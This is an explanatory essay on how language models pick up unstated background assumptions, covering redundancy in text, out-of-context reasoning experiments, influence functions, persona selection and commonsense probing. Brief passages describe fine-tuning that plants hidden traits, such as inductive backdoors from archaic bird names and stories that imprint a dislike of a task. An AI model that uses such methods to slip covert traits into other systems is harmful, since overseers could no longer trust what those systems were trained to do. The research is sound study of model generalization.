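The assumption most likely to be wrong was that writers avoid redundancy. To check it, Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and an online question-and-answer site, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They counted a case only if two separate classifiers and then a human reader agreed. The rate ranged from 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. By a rough calculation, a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most once in about 22,000, while even Wikipedia's rate is about one in 400.

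About 44% of these sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis. One reviewer, annoyed to find a lemon in a beer, added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained about watery oysters for several sentences, then wrote of being "fairly disappointed in the oysters". A Wikipedia article presented evidence from the diet and anatomy of Glaucosaurus, an extinct animal, then stated which group it most likely belonged to.

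Repetition makes sense if listeners sometimes miss things. Merrill and colleagues worked out that if speakers allow for this, repeating the first sentence several times should cancel the effect and restore the original direction of the test. Instead, the reversed test worked even better with the repetitions. Blank padding gave much the same improvement, so the models were probably just benefiting from extra steps of computation.

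They had more hope for explanations. A writer may find it cheaper to state a conclusion once the groundwork is in place, because the reader can now process it easily. If the cost of y falls by Δ(x, y) when x comes first, the score becomes

`Ê_p(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)`

where E(x, y) is what the original theory says the score should be. A premise often helps to explain what it entails. If that help is large enough, entailed sentences end up with higher scores, as in the experiments. The account also suggests why "or" behaves differently. "I saw James or Olivia" follows from "I saw James", but Olivia comes out of nowhere, so the first sentence hardly prepares the reader for the second.

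To test this, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "James lives in Tokyo", between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score should fall as the premise becomes a less direct explanation, and it did in the largest models. Results for smaller models were inconsistent, and Merrill and colleagues call the evidence weak. They also acknowledge that the reversal might come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from how people write.

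Another possible reading assumes a speaker who picks true sentences at random. An entailed sentence is the safest one for this speaker to say next, because it is true whenever the first sentence is, and entailed pairs therefore score highest. We would expect the reversed direction if the pressure to say true things shaped ordinary text more than the pressure to avoid redundancy. Like the explanation account, this reading needs something extra to handle "or".

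Writers sometimes state conclusions that their readers could have drawn, and this redundancy helps models learn background assumptions. "Olivia lives in Paris" implies "Olivia lives in France" only to a reader who knows that Paris is in France. When a writer includes both sentences, a model that has learned this unstated fact will predict the second one better.

### Whether form is enough

This work answers a well-known objection to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They view meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as the world or what a speaker intends to communicate. If they are right, a larger corpus or a better model would not help, because the training text contains only one side of that relation.

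Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen reply that people's intentions affect which sentences they write. Speakers try to be truthful and informative, and this leaves statistical evidence of how sentences relate in meaning. They also prove a more general result: any relation of meaning that makes some difference to what people write can be recovered from an ideal predictor's probabilities. The proof gives no method for recovering it, though, and leaves open whether any computer could carry one out.

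The reply succeeds if knowing what a sentence means is knowing what follows from it. It is weaker under Bender and Koller's own notion of meaning. In the miniature language, a perfect predictor could work out which utterances entail which, but it could not tell from the texts which of the three worlds was which. If someone swapped two worlds and adjusted the meanings of the utterances to match, every text would stay as likely as before. Similarly, a model could learn that having two cats entails having a cat without the text ever connecting the word "cat" to an animal. For many background assumptions this may not matter much. For example, someone planning an evening needs the link between owning a dog and having to be home by a certain time, which is a link between statements.

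Most background assumptions, however, are not entailments. "Dogs need walking" and "dropped glasses break" have exceptions, and the theorem gives no way to recover how common those exceptions are. The theorem would cover an assumption that held in every speaker's world, such as that people cannot walk through walls (except in fiction like ghost stories), because any sentence would count as entailing it.

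The speaker rule predicts that counting reported outcomes won't reveal such defaults. Suppose that four in five dropped glasses break and that listeners know it. "It didn't break" is then more informative than "it broke". With α set to 1 and equal costs, a Gricean speaker whose glass survived is about four times as likely to mention the outcome as one whose glass broke. But breakages are four times as common, so the two reports would appear in text about equally often. The same would be true if nine in ten glasses broke, or only six in ten. A reader would therefore have to learn how fragile glasses are from the wording, because people write "but it didn't break" and hardly ever "but it broke".

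## How training turns scattered clues into general assumptions

A single sentence such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is weak evidence that dropped glasses usually break. But a large corpus contains many sentences like it, and that one fact helps predict them all.

### One fact, many passages

The fact that dogs need walking helps a model predict that a dog will be at the door when the heroine of a story gets home late, that a dog owner looking for a flat will ask about parks, and that a dog owner with a broken leg will ask his neighbour a favour. None of these passages states the fact. In pretraining, each one shifts the model's parameters slightly. The parts of these shifts that many passages have in common add up, while the part that comes from a detail peculiar to one passage, such as the name of the heroine's street, tends to be lost among the shifts from other passages.

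Suppose that representing the fact doubles the probability a model assigns to one word in each of 10,000 passages. Each doubling reduces prediction error by one bit, so representing the fact reduces it by 10,000 bits. The model could get the same reduction on those passages by memorising the 10,000 words separately, but that would use far more of its limited capacity and wouldn't help it predict new ones.

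Training adds up small shifts, but for most background assumptions it is a conjecture that the result is a single general fact. A model could instead learn separate habits, such as putting dogs by doors in stories and parks in dog owners' emails. Either the general fact or the separate habits would lower the prediction error, but the difference would show up in a new kind of text, such as an evening schedule, where none of the old habits applies.

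Researchers can test for this by training a model on clues of one kind and then asking it questions of another kind.

### Hidden facts in fine-tuning data

Most such experiments use fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They test out-of-context reasoning, in which the model must use or combine facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on examples that implied a fact without stating it, then asked the model about that fact directly.

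| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities | The city is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a detectable lean towards the right answer |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote correct definitions of most of the simple functions |
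| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

The Locations task used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single distance revealed the answer. The fine-tuned models could also answer questions about topics the examples never mentioned. When asked what people eat in City 50337, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Learning only to complete sentences about distances would not produce that result.

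The Coins task shows how weak each clue can be. If a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, one head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by only 8/7. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence. The models rarely stated the bias accurately, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

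Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden fact during training or had only memorised the examples and worked out the answer when asked. They put up to 200 of the examples directly in the prompt of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, and didn't let it reason step by step. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on three of the five, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden fact during training.

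The models struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function to the output of another, even after training on examples of this with other functions. They also did poorly in absolute terms on the mixture task, where the hidden functions had no names. That result matters here because background assumptions are unlabeled too. Ordinary text has no recurring tag to mark the sentences that bear on whether dogs need walking.

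GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of them it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage there was in drawing the conclusion from that data. Both models are now far behind the best models.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning a newer model, Kimi-K2.6, on text closer to ordinary writing. The training set was 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets but shows signs of disliking the work. One helper's fingers stop on the keys, as though the request "had turned the air viscous". The researchers used two other models to check the stories and threw out any in which the narration stated the preference outright. After training, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone. Nobody in the stories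 makes such a choice, so the model had to infer a preference from body language and then apply it to a decision.

### From an example to a known description

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a different kind of inference. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the explanation that fits it best, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of how the chatbots talk. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave the models a conversation in one of these styles, presented the replies as the models' own earlier answers, and asked the models for their name.

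GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, but it already did so 49% of the time before seeing any German. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini showed no effect.

In a second experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a model that hadn't learned them took all seven. Learning a description first therefore made the matching behaviour easier to learn. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often during the early rounds, but the rate later fell below its starting level, possibly because further training overwrote the descriptions.

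Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The model might take two hidden steps, from German text to "answers in German" and from there to "Pangolin". Or training might have stored the name and the description close together, so that German text activates both. Only the first would let a model answer questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written the text. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

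A model that seems to rely on a background assumption may only be associating words. If it mentions a walk whenever a dog comes up, it may be drawing a conclusion about the dog, or it may just have learned to associate "dog" with "walk".

### What fine-tuning cannot show about pretraining

All of these models had finished pretraining before the experiments began. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, how far it is from Sydney and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to a familiar place. At the start of pretraining, a model has no such concepts to attach clues to, and it has to form the ideas of a dog, a walk and a need from the same text that contains the clues. The experiments therefore show that training can select a familiar explanation for scattered evidence, but they are much weaker evidence that it can build a new one. The best counterexample in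 Treutlein and colleagues' work is that models also learned functions such as x + 883, which must have been rare in their pretraining data, although that data certainly included addition.

Fine-tuning data is also unusually clean. The City 50337 examples had much the same form and gave consistent evidence, apart from some noise that the researchers added to the distances. In pretraining, the clues to a background assumption are scattered among billions of irrelevant passages, and some of them conflict, since glasses can bounce and dogs can talk in fiction. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make the task harder, but say the greater variety of pretraining text might help. Researchers can't settle this with fine-tuning experiments, because those experiments use narrow datasets.

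### Tracing answers back to pretraining text

A more direct approach is to ask which pretraining documents a model's answer depends on. The ideal test would be to delete a document, train the model again from scratch and compare the answers, but that takes a whole training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. In their standard form, the influence of a document z on an answer q is

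`influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)`

L is the model's prediction error, and ∇L(z) is how the error on z changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error over the training text curves around the model's current parameters. Dividing by H corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. A document gets a high score if learning to predict it better would also make the answer more probable. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so every study approximates it.

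In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

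The documents that influenced answers to math questions mostly showed how to solve the same kind of problem with other numbers. For example, many of the documents that influenced answers about the slope of a line contained the formula or code for it. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was not generally true of factual questions. We would expect this pattern if many passages contribute to one general piece of knowledge. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the most influential documents may instead have been too rare to appear in their sample of the pretraining data. They consider this unlikely because answers to many of the arithmetic steps did appear in the sample and had little influence.

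Even for plain facts, the most influential passages often don't state the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages that their 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. For about half of some 5,400 facts, none of the ten most influential passages stated or implied the fact. An ordinary keyword search more often found a passage that did. But one more training step on an influential passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the keyword search.

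Some of the influential passages supported the answer only if the reader already held the right background assumption. For instance, when the model had to name a person's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others made an answer more likely in general by mentioning a common name or place. The passages may also look more indirect than they were, because the researchers measured influence at the end of training, when a model that learned a fact early gains little from seeing it stated again. Chang and colleagues also found that in larger and longer-trained models, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

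Influence scores are only estimates, so two studies from late 2026 removed text and retrained models without it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact and, for less common names, every sentence that mentioned either one. Accuracy fell by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

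This small drop understates how much the explicit statements mattered. The full model had learned about 660 facts, and the model retrained without the supporting sentences missed 261 of them, about 40%. It made up for most of this loss by getting other questions right, partly because a model that has seen fewer mentions of Warsaw is less likely to give it as the answer to questions about other capitals. The retrained model still got about 400 of the original facts right. It may have inferred these from related text or made an informed guess from a name, and the filter may have missed some sentences.

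Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at the ten most influential sentences for facts that the retrained model had lost. About 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The 66% figure is inflated because their scoring method gives higher scores to very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The clearest evidence that pretraining uses indirect clues comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the rule that requires "themselves" rather than "itself" in "the patients didn't investigate themselves". For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and trained again from scratch. One of the removed sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the right pronoun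 but a simpler structure than the pattern being studied.

Removing the indirect evidence for a pattern reduced accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models tested, with a median extra loss of about 12 points. Sentences containing the pattern itself made up at most about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and usually far less. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern hardly affected accuracy on most of the others, although the effect was somewhat larger for related patterns.

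These models had only 67 million parameters, and Dai and colleagues found the largest losses in patterns the models had barely learned in the first place. But the models were trained from scratch on real text, which avoids the main objection to the fine-tuning experiments.

People rarely state their background assumptions or the rules of grammar, but nearly everything they write conforms to both. A reasonable guess is that models learn the two in similar ways. But none of these studies removed the clues to an everyday assumption, such as that dogs need walking, to see whether the model would still make it.

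### Inferring who is writing

A passage contains clues about its writer as well as about the world. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text well requires a model to use them. He describes a writer with beliefs B and desires D, who forms an intention I and produces an utterance U. The training text contains only the utterances, so a language model learns their overall probability:

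`p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)`

The sum includes all the beliefs, desires and intentions a writer might have. Once the model has part of a document, some of these become much more likely than others, and the best prediction of the next sentence depends on which ones are likely. For example, someone who has written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs about vegetables.

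Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten claims by a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next claim in 10,000 such articles. Although the encyclopaedia as a whole contradicted itself, each article the network produced was mostly consistent with one type of author, and the types appeared in roughly the same proportions as in the encyclopaedia.

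By the fifth item in an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible accuracy after five claims if the two sets of claims are equally large and don't overlap, because an author who believes everything will sometimes pick all five from the same set by chance. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author made it write as that type 89% of the time.

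Real writers are much more complicated, but Andreas points to something similar in a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a reviewer was pleased or annoyed, and predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen the ratings. Setting that unit to a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

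If this is right, a pretrained model has learned the different background assumptions of many kinds of writer, and the text so far determines which ones it uses. In one of Andreas's examples, a physicist called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. A version of GPT-3 continued the story with Pat predicting that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first, and the model added that this was wrong. Andreas doesn't claim that models do this reliably, and the same model also produced a story in which a woman who never ate grilled cheese until her mother died had eaten it throughout her childhood.

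A model can infer when a writer lived. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention one such result, in which a model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

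The model seems to have worked out the date from the vocabulary in a list of bird names, though the list doesn't mention the date or the number of states. Every writer assumes a date, but few need to state it. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who uses such names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, so training on them makes a nineteenth-century speaker more probable. The training may instead have made old-fashioned text of every kind more likely, without the model assuming any particular date. Both explanations predict that the model would answer "38" when asked how many states there are.

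### What post-training reinforces and overrides

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends Andreas's idea to chatbots. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues say the idea isn't original to them and that they don't know how complete an explanation it is.

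Post-training seems to mostly change which existing knowledge and traits the assistant draws on. Internal features that researchers identify in a pretrained model usually keep their meaning after post-training. For example, a feature that is active when people in the training text are sarcastic makes the assistant sarcastic when researchers turn it up. The assistant can therefore pick up background assumptions from human writers that don't fit it, as when a chatbot refers to "our ancestors".

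On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give such an answer. Rewarding accurate, careful answers reinforces what accurate, careful writers take for granted. Training on the old bird names instead overrode the assumption that the assistant lives in the present. The strength of the evidence also depends on the prompt. In inoculation prompting, developers reword the training prompts to ask explicitly for an unwanted behaviour. Giving the requested answer then reveals little about the character, so the behaviour is less likely to spread to other situations. By the same reasoning, a model that learned the old bird names from requests for "the name used in 1880" should keep the assumption that the assistant lives in the present.

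Developers can also add evidence about the assistant before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that inserts short first-person reflections into pretraining documents. The reflections follow a written set of principles, and a special marker for the assistant precedes each one. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to a character the model has already learned.

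*Story Imprinting* describes an experiment in which an assistant was fine-tuned on stories about helpful and dismissive characters. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. It also picked up traits more often from characters at Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities. All of the characters were human, so the stories contained no direct evidence about an AI assistant. If the traits spread because the assistant and the characters are alike, then post-training doesn't fully separate the assistant from the people in its training text, and unstated assumptions may spread in the same way.

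Selecting a character can only bring out assumptions that the model has already learned. If pretraining left a gap because writers of every kind omit the same fact, a more careful persona will have the same gap, and developers would have to fill it with new examples.

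## Tests of what models take for granted, from BERT to large models

Developers can fill such a gap only if they know it is there. Researchers look for gaps by testing the trained model rather than reading its training text, because a model may have inferred an assumption that no writer stated. They mostly use three methods, each of which can make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is.

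### Three ways to probe a model

The simplest test is a sentence with a gap, such as "A bear has ___". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the researchers check how high "claws" ranks. A high rank may only mean that "bear" and "claws" often occur near each other. A low rank is also hard to interpret, because "teeth", "fur" and even "arrived" are good ways to finish the sentence.

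Researchers can also compare the probabilities that a model gives to two whole sentences. If a model has learned who buys what, "The teacher bought the laptop" should get a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". This method needs no instructions, so it works on a model that has had no post-training. But rare words and extra words also lower a sentence's probability, and words that suit the topic raise it. Researchers therefore make the two sentences as similar as they can, and hope that any remaining difference in probability reflects the model's knowledge.

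The third method is to ask the model directly, with a plain question ("Do bears have claws?"), a request to rate a statement from 1 to 5, or a choice between options. This is closest to how people use chatbots, but a model can fail because it didn't follow the instructions, and a model that says yes to everything will pass any test made up of only true statements. Some models also favour whichever option comes first. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) corrects for this by offering the model a choice between an object's usual colour and another colour, then repeating the choice with the order reversed. It counts an association as firm only if the model picks the usual colour both times.

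### Guessing the bear

Weir and colleagues used sentences that gave a thing's properties and left a gap for its name. The properties came from a psychological study in which volunteers listed what they associated with everyday things. The researchers tested two sizes each of BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text.

Weir and colleagues wrote prompts describing 266 things, adding one property at a time up to ten, for a total of 2,660. Given "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa predicted dog, cat and fox. After the researchers added "is big" and "has claws", bear came second, behind cat. After they also added "has teeth", "is an animal", "eats", "is brown" and "lives in woods", bear came first.

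They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the right word, averaged over all prompts. A model that ranks the right word first, second and fourth on three prompts scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. The models chose from about 21,000 words, so random guessing would score almost zero.

The best model scored 0.23 when given one property, and the four models scored between 0.5 and 0.85 when given ten. A score of 0.23 could come from always ranking the right word fourth or fifth, or from ranking it first in just under a quarter of prompts and nowhere in the rest. A model that always ranked the right word second would score 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 doesn't establish that the first guess is usually right, although Weir and colleagues interpret it that way. At 0.85, the first guess must be right at least 70% of the time. No model could score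 a perfect 1, because some lists fit more than one thing. The ten properties of a buffalo, for example, also describe a cow.

Visual properties such as having fur helped the models less than facts about what a thing does or where it lives. This fits earlier findings that models trained only on text are weak on what things look like. However, perceptual properties applied to an average of about six things in the dataset, and non-perceptual ones to about three, so the visual clues would have been less useful to a person too.

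Reversing the test exposed more of its weaknesses. For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", the larger RoBERTa model's top answers were teeth, claws, eyes, ears and horns, while the volunteers had listed fur, claws, teeth, cubs and paws. Horns are a mistake, but the scoring also penalised the model for eyes and ears, which bears do have and which the volunteers presumably left out because they were too obvious to list.

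The same model lost most of its score on prompts of this form without the words "Everyone knows that", though its knowledge of bears can't have changed. A model can also get an answer right only because it gives the same answer for most objects. The two BERT models completed nearly every sentence of the form "a ladder is made of ___" with "wood", which is a good answer for a ladder but was also the smaller model's first guess for a sock.

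### Probabilities and real frequencies

Gordon and Van Durme compared how often people mention things with how often they happen. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison with language models. They used American statistics to estimate how often various events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in a person's lifetime. They then collected three models' probabilities for the corresponding verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___", and the verbs' frequencies in Google's word counts.

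To measure the distance between two sets of shares, P and Q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over all the actions a:

`D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))`

This distance is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The distance from reality was 2.94 for the raw counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All three models therefore did worse than the raw counts, although RoBERTa was close. The models were more accurate than the counts for some common actions, such as eating and blinking, but less accurate for breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated how often people die because it trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which trained on web pages, overestimated how often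 people are arrested or murdered.

These numbers are good evidence that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to how often things happen, but weak evidence about whether the model has absorbed the assumption that people breathe. Models are trained to predict what people write, and people seldom write "The person is breathing". Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies, but tested them because other researchers were using them as a stand-in for plausibility.

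The models also described some sensational outcomes. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one model described water running in a steady stream, while the largest GPT-2 wrote that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". That continuation was randomly sampled. When the researchers instead searched for a highly probable continuation, the same model described water gushing out of the sink. But the search also produced "he was arrested" for a man who received a parking ticket.

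Shwartz and Choi then tried to use disconfirmed expectations, sentences such as "but it didn't break" that reveal what the writer expected. They tested this on COPA, a set of questions that involve choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One example is whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl. At first they scored sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite" and chose the option with the most probable sentence. They then added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which sound natural only if the reader expected her to lose it.

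Without the extra sentences, the five models had scored between 43% and 61%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 55%. The extra sentences lowered accuracy for four models and raised it by one point for the fifth. One model wrongly judged it plausible that a cook had no onions left, yet his or her eyes "did not water". The model had connected onions with watering eyes but failed to account for the "not". The results show that these models were too insensitive to negation to judge such sentences in a test, though models may still learn from disconfirmed expectations during training.

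### The dispute over typical colours

Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the right answers from Wikipedia, where the colour word that most often came before "banana" was "green". In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They included spinach in every batch and rejected the work of anyone who didn't rate it as mostly green. The researchers sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as shirts.

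The researchers used the ratings to measure reporting bias directly. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word before any-colour objects in about 20% of mentions, but before one-colour objects in fewer than 6%. Someone who guessed each object's colour from these counts would be right 36.3% of the time. The best small model was right 37.6% of the time, even though the researchers tried several phrasings for each object and kept the one that worked best. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

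A year later, Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects. They used one phrasing throughout ("It is known that most carrots have the color ___") and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the 11 colour words. Some prompts began with solved examples. The largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

| Source of the answer | All 521 objects | Objects with one typical colour |
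|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, larger version, best phrasing | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters, five examples | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion, five examples | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion, no examples | 42.6% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion, five examples | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion, five examples | 63.1% | 82.3% |

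The largest models improved most over the word counts on one-colour objects, where the text is least helpful. As PaLM grew, the correlation between its answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. If the larger models had only memorised which colour words appear next to which objects, their answers should not have moved closer to people's ratings and away from the word counts.

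The examples in the prompt mattered as much as size. PaLM can hardly have learned the colours of hundreds of objects from five examples, so it must have had much of that knowledge already. Researchers who tested it without examples would have concluded that one of the largest models in the world was barely better than a method that counts words. Rewording the question also raised GPT-3's score without examples from 55.5% to 62.2%.

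Liu and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, the counts cover only sequences of two or three words, so they miss longer passages that state an object's usual colour, and a large model may remember more of those. Second, the counts come from Google's books, not from the models' training text, some of which is unknown. Liu and colleagues doubt that the difference in sources could account for a score above 80%. If the larger models relied on longer passages, they still overcame the misleading counts, but by remembering statements rather than inferring what nobody had said.

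The small models were no better than counting, but it was wrong to conclude that text itself was the limit for colour. By 2022 the largest models had closed most of this gap. Liu and colleagues examined ten remaining PaLM errors on one-colour objects, and only one (a red picnic basket) was a clear mistake. The result may not carry over to other properties or other kinds of model. Kamath and colleagues found no similar benefit from scale in image-and-text models, although they warn that this could change at much larger sizes.

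### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Unlike colour, which is a single property, an assumption about events, such as who teaches whom, depends on how several words fit together. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested assumptions about events by swapping the participants in a sentence, which keeps the words the same. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible, while "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny", which is merely unlikely.

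The five language models tested gave the impossible version the lower probability in 93% to 98% of pairs, and the unlikely version the lower probability in 74% to 84%. People's ratings were lower for the impossible version in 100% of pairs and for the unlikely version in 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely pairs, and the largest, MPT with 30 billion parameters, did best but still fell short of people.

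The comparison with people is uneven. Kauf and colleagues dropped participants who did not rate the possible sentences clearly above the impossible ones, which partly explains the perfect human score. Each human score also averages the ratings of about 20 people. And people rated the likely and unlikely versions only about half as far apart as the possible and impossible ones.

Models could also get the impossible pairs right with little knowledge of events. A tiny network trained on a million words got 80% of them right, though it was no better than chance on the unlikely pairs. It may have learned that words for people tend to come before "bought" and words for objects after it, which would be enough to reject a laptop buying a teacher.

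In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) removed some of this help by using sets of sentences that differ in one word. They chose the words so that a possible event could fit the topic less well than an impossible one.

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
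| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The 35 models, which included Llama 3 and Gemma 2, generally preferred the doctor to the stamp. But when the choice was between a possible, off-topic word such as "guest" and an impossible, on-topic one such as "medication", every model scored at or below chance. The results were similar in Mandarin. In Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on this comparison never rose above chance at any model size or point in training, although it improved on all the other comparisons.

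This result may reflect a fault in the probe rather than a serious gap in the model's knowledge. People are unlikely to write that either a guest or a medication discovered a cure, so both words have a very low probability, and the model will assign a higher one to the word that fits a passage about disease. It could do so even if it represents the fact that medications don't discover things.

A less adversarial test gave better results. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases, each with four endings. One set describes baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable, because no possible world could make sense of it). The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models clearly separated the four categories, while those from a strong method that used no neural network did not. Unlike the models'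 probabilities, people's likelihood ratings did not separate impossible events from inconceivable ones, since people rated both equally close to zero. People easily made the distinction, however, when the researchers asked them to sort the phrases into categories.

### Looking inside the model

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, bypassed the output probabilities altogether. As a model reads a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers at each word, called its hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state h at the final full stop for pairs of sentences from the cake-baking set, for example one probable and one impossible, and averaged the differences:

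`v = average of [h(probable) − h(impossible)]`

This gives a direction v in the model's internal space. For a new pair of sentences, they checked which hidden state h lay further along v, as measured by the product h · v. They then tried the directions on three other datasets, including the two that contain the teacher-and-laptop sentences and the parking-ticket and disease sentences.

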